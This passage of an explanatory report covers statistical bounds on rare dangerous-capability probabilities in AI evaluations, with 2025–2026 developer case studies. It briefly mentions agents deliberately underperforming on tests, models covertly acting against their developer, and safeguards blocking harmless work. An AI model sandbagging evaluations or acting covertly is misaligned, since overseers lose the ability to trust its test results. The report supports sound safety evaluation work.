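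No fixed margin protects against every missed route. If the software flaw in the network example always led to full control, instead of one time in ten, the typical estimate would still be 10⁻⁶, but it would be about 100 times too low instead of 11.

### The cost of false alarms

With a margin of ten, the model at L/5 fails 26% of the time instead of 3.6%. Developers may respond by adding safeguards that also affect harmless uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company's conservative safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, although they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model because GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards can interfere with legitimate work.

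Whether a margin is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is and on how many models are dangerous. At s = 2, a margin of ten prevents about 41 wrong passes for every 100 models at 5L and causes about 22 wrong fails for every 100 models at L/5. If the two kinds of model are equally common, the margin is worthwhile when a wrong pass is more than about half as bad as a wrong fail. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, a wrong pass has to be about 54 times as bad as a wrong fail. That ratio is plausible for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but not for every kind of misuse.

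False alarms are often easier to correct after release than wrong passes, because a developer can adjust the safeguards after seeing which harmless requests they block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1's updated safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still block some benign uses. A developer may discover a wrong pass only after someone has used the model to cause harm.

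### How developers argued for inability in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, some developers added safeguards without first establishing that a model was dangerous. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covers tests of whether the models could help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. OpenAI similarly treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had with ChatGPT agent.

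In a statement preserved by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company documents, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that one of its 2025 models could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen a precautionary approach. Under such a policy, a test that finds no successes is not enough to justify releasing a model without safeguards.

OpenAI made a clearer inability claim in July 2026, when it ruled out GPT-5.6 having reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under its framework for dangerous capabilities, a model can reach that level by developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol search for flaws over several days with large amounts of computing power, but the model produced no working exploit of critical severity in any of the software tested. OpenAI then applied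 the conclusion to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they did worse on other cyber tests.

OpenAI also found that Sol failed because, although it searched widely enough, it was poor at deciding which flaws to pursue and how to turn crashes into controlled attacks. This explanation is better evidence than a list of failures alone, because it identifies a weakness that might block many routes. It would be less reassuring if Sol sometimes overcame that weakness by luck.

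Irregular, an outside firm, reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting new flaws in current software and hardware, but none of the nine hardest. A model with a 20% chance of solving each of those nine would still fail all of them 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute tested Sol on expert-level challenges and long attack simulations, and found it stronger than GPT-5.5.

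By September, OpenAI had a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, which *Path to Astra* announced had met the Critical threshold. This does not show that the earlier decision about GPT-5.6 was wrong, since Astra is a different model. In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI still placed the cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High for AI self-improvement, so inability claims remained relevant in that area.

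Anthropic's claims in 2026 concerned CB-2, a biological and chemical threshold that a model reaches if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concluded from a range of tests that this model also fell short, partly because it still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

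For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked experts to use the model in two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. According to the results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. But 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed the decision. He also doubted that, if a model did cross the threshold, the method would detect this before release.

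In a related claim about the risk that a model acts against its developer, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

These arguments rely on observed failures, expert judgment and comparisons between models, not on importance sampling, splitting or weighted ensemble. OpenAI estimated some low probabilities for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by direct sampling and for a different purpose. It used Sol to generate new final answers to past ChatGPT conversations and an automatic grader to find violations of its policies. It forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers. Estimating a rate that low with a 10% relative error takes about 1.2 million answers, which is feasible for short replies but not for cyberattacks that last several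 days.

So far, the rare-event methods for language models have appeared in research papers, including those by Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues. There is no sign that an undershoot from these methods decided any of the releases described here. But direct tests with few attempts have the same weakness. If a model had a 2% chance of producing a complete exploit in each multi-day search, there would be a 55% chance that 30 independent searches all failed.

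## What would a valid upper bound require?

To claim that a model's chance of completing a task is below a limit, an evaluator needs a valid upper confidence bound. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, require the stated confidence to hold at every sample size and for every distribution the data could come from. The bootstrap and the usual normal approximations do not meet this standard. Unbiased estimates alone are enough to construct a lower bound on a probability that meets it, but an upper bound requires further knowledge of the estimator or the system.

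### Lower bounds

By Markov's inequality, dividing an unbiased estimate of p by 20 gives a 95% lower bound on p. *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) applied this to importance sampling for probabilities that may be below 10⁻²⁰. Earlier methods used inequalities that require a number of samples proportional to 1/p. Markov's inequality works even with one sample, although the bound may then be far below p.

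With several independent estimates, the evaluator can divide by a smaller number. Gogate and colleagues showed that the lowest of k estimates, divided by a, is a valid lower bound with confidence at least 1 − 1/aᵏ. For five estimates and 95% confidence, a is 1.82. If the estimates are very skewed, the lowest may be tiny, and the highest gives a more useful bound even though it must be divided by 98.

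In the earlier network example, p is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, but most estimates include only the password route and are about 10⁻⁶. Suppose four of five estimates are like this and the fifth also includes the software flaw, which makes it 1.001 × 10⁻³. The lowest estimate gives a lower bound of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the highest gives a lower bound of 1.02 × 10⁻⁵, just below the true value. The evaluator has to choose whether to use the lowest or the highest estimate before seeing the data.

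Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, proved that a stronger method, which other statisticians had proposed in 2003, is valid at every sample size. To test whether p could be as low as m, the evaluator divides each estimate Xᵢ by m and finds the largest value of

(1 − t + tX₁/m) × … × (1 − t + tXₙ/m)

for t between 0 and 1. If it is at least 20, p exceeds m with 95% confidence. For a single estimate this is the same as Markov's inequality. For 20 estimates that all equal 10⁻⁶, it gives a lower bound of 0.86 × 10⁻⁶, whereas a twentieth of their average is only 0.05 × 10⁻⁶.

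### Why there is no matching upper bound

Suppose an estimator returns 10⁻⁶ in every run, so its mean is 10⁻⁶. If it instead returned 0.1 once in 10,000 runs, its mean would rise to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But in 99% of experiments with 100 runs, the evaluator would still see only values of 10⁻⁶, exactly as before.

A valid 95% upper bound must be at least 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ in 95% of experiments with the changed estimator. The two estimators usually produce the same data, so the bound must also be that high in about 95% of experiments with the original estimator, even though its true mean is 11 times lower.

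The rare value could be much larger than 0.1, because importance weights have no general limit. If it is 5,000, the mean is about 0.5, and the chance of seeing no changed value in 100 runs is still 99%. Making the rare value rarer and larger can bring the mean arbitrarily close to 1 while making the change almost impossible to detect. An upper bound valid for all these estimators must therefore equal 1 in at least 95% of experiments, even when every run returns 10⁻⁶. Such a bound is useless, because every probability is at most 1.

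Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a general theorem of this kind. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates it with its corollaries. An evaluator who knows that the mean is one of two given values still cannot reliably tell from a sample which one it is, even if they decide when to stop sampling as the data come in. A valid confidence set still exists, but "not a useful one", according to *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025).

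The theorem, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states in modern form, concerns quantities with no limit in either direction. Estimates of a probability cannot be negative, so lower bounds exist because no rare, hugely negative value can pull the mean down unnoticed. To get an upper bound, the evaluator also has to rule out rare, hugely positive values.

### Counting failures

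Direct sampling rules them out because each run counts as either 0 or 1. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n failures and no successes, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound. The evaluator with 3,000 failed attempts can claim that p is below 0.001, which is a thousand times the agent's true rate of one in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million failures without a success.

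If there are successes, an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 gives upper bounds of about 4.7/n for one success and 6.3/n for two. In the earlier example with five expected successes, an evaluator who saw only two got an upper bound of 4.3 from the usual formula, which is too low. The exact method gives 6.3, which is above the true value of five.

The 3/n rule covers routes that nobody has thought of, because a success counts the same however the agent achieves it. But the attempts have to be independent and take place under the conditions the claim is about. The rule also fails if the agent deliberately underperforms.

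Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound for any results between 0 and 1, including partial scores, but *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* notes that it can be quite conservative. For 3,000 failures, it gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.022, which is 22 times the bound from the 3/n rule.

### Importance sampling with a known largest weight

Suppose the evaluator knows that no successful run has an importance weight above C. Then p is at most C times the proposal's success rate. If n samples from the proposal contain no success, that rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3C/n is an upper bound on p.

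This works very well in the earlier example of six choices in a row, where only one sequence succeeds and its weight is 0.000064. The evaluator saw 47 successes in 3,000 runs. The exact method gives an upper bound of about 60 expected successes, which puts p below 60 × 0.000064 / 3,000, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The true value is 10⁻⁶. With 3,000 direct attempts, the lowest possible bound would have been about 0.001.

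The evaluator knew C in that case because there was only one way to succeed. In the network example, suppose the proposal makes the agent succeed through the password route in half of all runs but makes success through the software flaw ten times rarer. If all successes on the same route have equal weights, each password success has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and each success through the flaw has a weight of 10. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of containing no success through the flaw.

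An evaluator who takes the largest observed weight as C then concludes that p is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, less than a fifth of its true value. With the correct C of 10, the 1,000 runs can't rule out a contribution from the flaw of 3 × 10 / 1,000, or 0.03, which is ten times the bound from 1,000 failed direct attempts. The evaluator therefore has to know C for every route, including routes that haven't appeared in any run.

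The bound 3C/n is better than direct sampling only if C is below 1. This requires the proposal to make every successful run more likely than it was under the original system, not just make the event more common overall.

#### Mixing in the original system

Angell and colleagues draw part of the sample from the original system, which guarantees some value of C even when the routes are unknown. If 10% of the runs come from the original system, then Q(x) is at least 0.1 × P(x) for every run x, so no weight can exceed 10.

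But with C = 10, the bound after no successes is 30/n, ten times as large as with direct sampling, because only a tenth of the runs can provide evidence about a route that the rest of the proposal never produces. Raising the original system's share to half gives 6/n, and the bound matches direct sampling only when all the runs come from the original system. The mixture is still useful for estimation because it prevents extreme weights.

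For language models, the evaluator has to choose between the original model and the altered one once per answer. If the evaluator instead mixes their probabilities at each token, each token's ratio is at most 10, but the weight of a T-token answer could be as large as 10ᵀ.

#### Splitting

In multilevel splitting, no run has a weight above 1. If each starting run's copies continue separately from those of other starting runs, its total contribution is also between 0 and 1, so a valid upper bound exists. But without further knowledge, the evaluator has to allow for an unseen starting run that contributes 1, so the bound from n starting runs is again about 3/n.

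Twenty repetitions of the network experiment use 2,000 starting runs in total. If none of them finds the software flaw, the typical estimate is 10⁻⁶, but the valid upper bound is about 0.0015. If the evaluator could prove that no foothold leads to full control more than one time in ten, the bound would fall to about 0.00015. That proof would have to cover every kind of foothold, including those no run has reached.

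### A known limit on the scatter

An evaluator can also get an upper bound from a known limit on the relative error of a single estimate. Call this limit r. The average of N independent estimates then has a relative error of at most r/√N. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, the chance that the average is below half of p is at most

(r²/N) / (r²/N + 1/4).

If an evaluator averages N = 76r² independent estimates, where r is the standard deviation of one estimate divided by its mean, the average has at most a 5% chance of falling below half the true probability. Twice the average is therefore a 95% upper bound. For log-normal estimates whose logarithms have standard deviation s = 2, r² is about 54, so the evaluator needs about 4,100 estimates.

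Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the number of estimates this method needs to about 4,000r², or 214,000 at s = 2. The median-of-means method needs only 336r², or about 18,000 at s = 2. The evaluator divides the estimates into 21 groups of 16r², averages each group, and takes the median of the 21 averages. Each average has at most a 20% chance of being below half of p. The median can be that low only if at least 11 of the averages are, which has a probability below 0.1%. Twice the median is therefore a 99.9% upper bound on p.

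The evaluator has to know r in advance. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) stresses that methods of this kind need a known limit on the variance or a similar quantity, and that mean estimation is impossible without one, by a theorem of Bahadur and Savage. The confidence interval has to widen without bound as the assumed limit on the variance rises.

Calculating r from the data has the same problem as error bars. In the network example, the true relative error of one splitting estimate is about 9, so an evaluator would need about 6,200 repetitions for a 95% bound. But if every repetition misses the flaw, the relative error calculated from them is only about 0.3, and seven repetitions would seem to be enough. There is a 93% chance that all seven miss the flaw, and the evaluator would then report an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, again less than a fifth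 of p.

For direct sampling, a limit on r would be circular. A single attempt has r² of about 1/p, so establishing that r² is at most a million requires already knowing that p is at least about one in a million.

### Enclosing the whole event

Another approach is to find a larger event that certainly contains the dangerous one and is easier to describe. Its probability cannot be lower than p, so a good estimate of it serves as an upper bound. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* introduced one such method, Deep-PrAE, for testing systems such as self-driving cars. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) describe it more fully in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*.

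The method treats each simulation as a list of random numbers with a known distribution, such as how hard the car in front brakes at different moments. It assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if one list leads to a crash, so does every list that is at least as extreme in every position. For example, if the car in front brakes with strengths 3 and 4 in two successive periods and there is no crash, the assumption implies that strengths of 2 and 1 cannot cause a crash either.

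Each safe simulation therefore proves that a box of milder cases is also safe. The evaluator runs a first batch of simulations and combines the boxes from all the safe ones. The region outside the combined boxes must contain every possible crash, including types that no simulation has produced.

This region's boundary has many corners, and an efficient proposal has to cover the most likely point near each of them. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary. They adjust its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes, so the region it labels dangerous still contains every crash. An optimization program then finds the most likely points of that region one after another, until they cover all of it. They estimate the region's probability by importance sampling around these points.

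If the neural network is poor, the region is larger than necessary and the bound is looser, but the bound remains valid. Formally, for a chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the bound falls below (1 − ε)p with probability at most δ. The number of simulations required grows only with a power of log(1/p).

#### The driving test

In the main test, a self-driving car follows a human-driven one for 60 seconds. The car in front changes its acceleration at random every four seconds, so each simulation depends on 15 random numbers. A crash occurs if the gap between the cars closes.

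To assess whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, Deep-PrAE needed about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds for a relative error of about 1%. Arief and colleagues estimated that direct sampling would take 3.7 months. The neural network reduced the number of points that the proposal had to cover from 5,644 to 42.

The 1% error applies to the probability of the enclosing region. The crash rate could be much lower, because the region may include many safe cases. To see how large the gap might be, the paper also estimates the probability of a smaller region that contains only crashes, which gives a lower bound on the crash rate.

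Deep-PrAE was also tested on simpler problems with known answers. One was a two-dimensional event with two main routes and, in one version, a probability of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. An importance sampling method that found only one route gave about half the true value, mostly with a reported relative error below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds even though its first batch of samples came from the method that had missed a route. In a test with a ten-step random walk, its upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value.

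#### The assumption behind the guarantee

The guarantee depends on monotonicity, because without it a safe simulation doesn't prove that milder ones are safe. To check for monotonicity in the driving test, Arief and colleagues took five of the 15 random numbers and plotted them two at a time, holding the rest fixed. The crashes looked monotone in these plots, but the plots cover only a small part of a 15-dimensional space, and the researchers call the driving problem close to monotone. Monotonicity could fail if, for example, earlier braking by the car in front made the car behind slow down sooner and avoid a later crash. The driving result is therefore good evidence that the method is practical, but its bound is not strictly proved.

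The assumption is much harder to justify for an AI agent attacking a network. The evaluator would need to describe each attempt with numbers chosen so that a failure at one setting rules out success at every setting that gives the agent less help. Computing time and the number of hints may not meet this requirement. For example, an agent that fails with a hint about the password could still succeed without it by looking for a software flaw. Arief and colleagues suggest that researchers might train a model to translate the inputs of a non-monotone problem into a monotone form, but they leave this to future work.

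### Bounds from milestones an agent never passed

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead use knowledge of the order in which an agent has to complete the parts of a task. They ask what an evaluator can conclude when an agent fails every test at every milestone. A valid upper bound has to allow for success rates too low to show up in that many tests.

They reanalyse the Gemini models' "Implement paper" record, with ten failures at each of four milestones. If the true success rates are p₁ to p₄, the chance of 40 failures is

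(1 − p₁)¹⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰ × (1 − p₃)¹⁰ × (1 − p₄)¹⁰.

For 97.5% confidence, the evaluator considers every set of rates for which this chance is at least 2.5%. Among these, the product of the four rates is largest when each is 1 − 40^(−1/40), or 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, about 0.006%.

#### What a failure erases

Someone who uses an agent to attack a network will usually let it try more than once, so the claim has to cover a series of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a single milestone as one attempt and set a 1% limit on the chance that the agent ever completes the task. The number of attempts this allows depends on what happens after a failure.

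If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, there are B − 3 places where such a run could end, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation that accounts for the attempts used up by failed runs raises the limit to 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes across all its attempts. With a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and above 1% in eleven. The same 40 failures therefore support the 1% limit for at most ten attempts.

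The difference is larger for long campaigns. To support a limit of 0.01% over a million attempts at a task with four milestones, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failed tests if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Many tasks fall between these cases. For example, a stolen password may keep working after a failed attack, while a defender who notices an intruder may close the connection. The evaluator has to know which kinds of progress survive a failed attempt before choosing a calculation.

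Before seeing any results, the evaluator should also decide how many tests to run and how to interpret the outcomes. If the agent passes even one test, the rule for cases where it fails every test no longer applies.

#### Why the bound is so low

Forty failed attempts at the complete task would limit the probability of success to 8.8% at the same confidence. Spreading the 40 failures over four milestones lowers the limit for one complete trial to 0.006%, almost 1,500 times lower. The improvement comes entirely from multiplying the four rates, which depends on the transport assumption that the agent's chances are never higher in deployment than in the tests.

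Suppose 5% of networks have their protection switched off, and the agent passes every milestone on these networks and none on the others. If each of the 40 tests uses a newly chosen network, the chance that the agent fails all of them is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. In that case the evaluator would certify a limit of 1%, although the agent completes the task on 5% of networks. The method is supposed to make such an error at most 2.5% of the time.

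Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Bishop and Povyakalo on testing the components of a software system. The result does not assume that components fail independently. Applied to the milestones, it gives a limit of about 9% for one trial, which is essentially the same as the limit from 40 failures at the complete task, so testing the parts separately has no advantage without the transport assumption.

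#### Routes outside the milestones

The calculation also assumes that the agent must pass every milestone in order and that there is no other route to the goal. The milestone tests do not check these assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge this and present their figures for "Implement paper" as a conditional calculation, not as a finding about the Gemini models.

In the network example, an evaluator might define four milestones on the password route and see ten failures at each. The calculation would then give an upper bound on the chance of success by that route, but the tests provide no information about the software flaw. If the agent had a 2% chance of getting in through the flaw, a claimed upper bound of 1% would be false even if the agent failed all 40 tests. To cover unknown routes too, the evaluator could add complete attempts in which the agent can use any method.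 By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 failures to bring the upper bound for a single attempt down to 1%.
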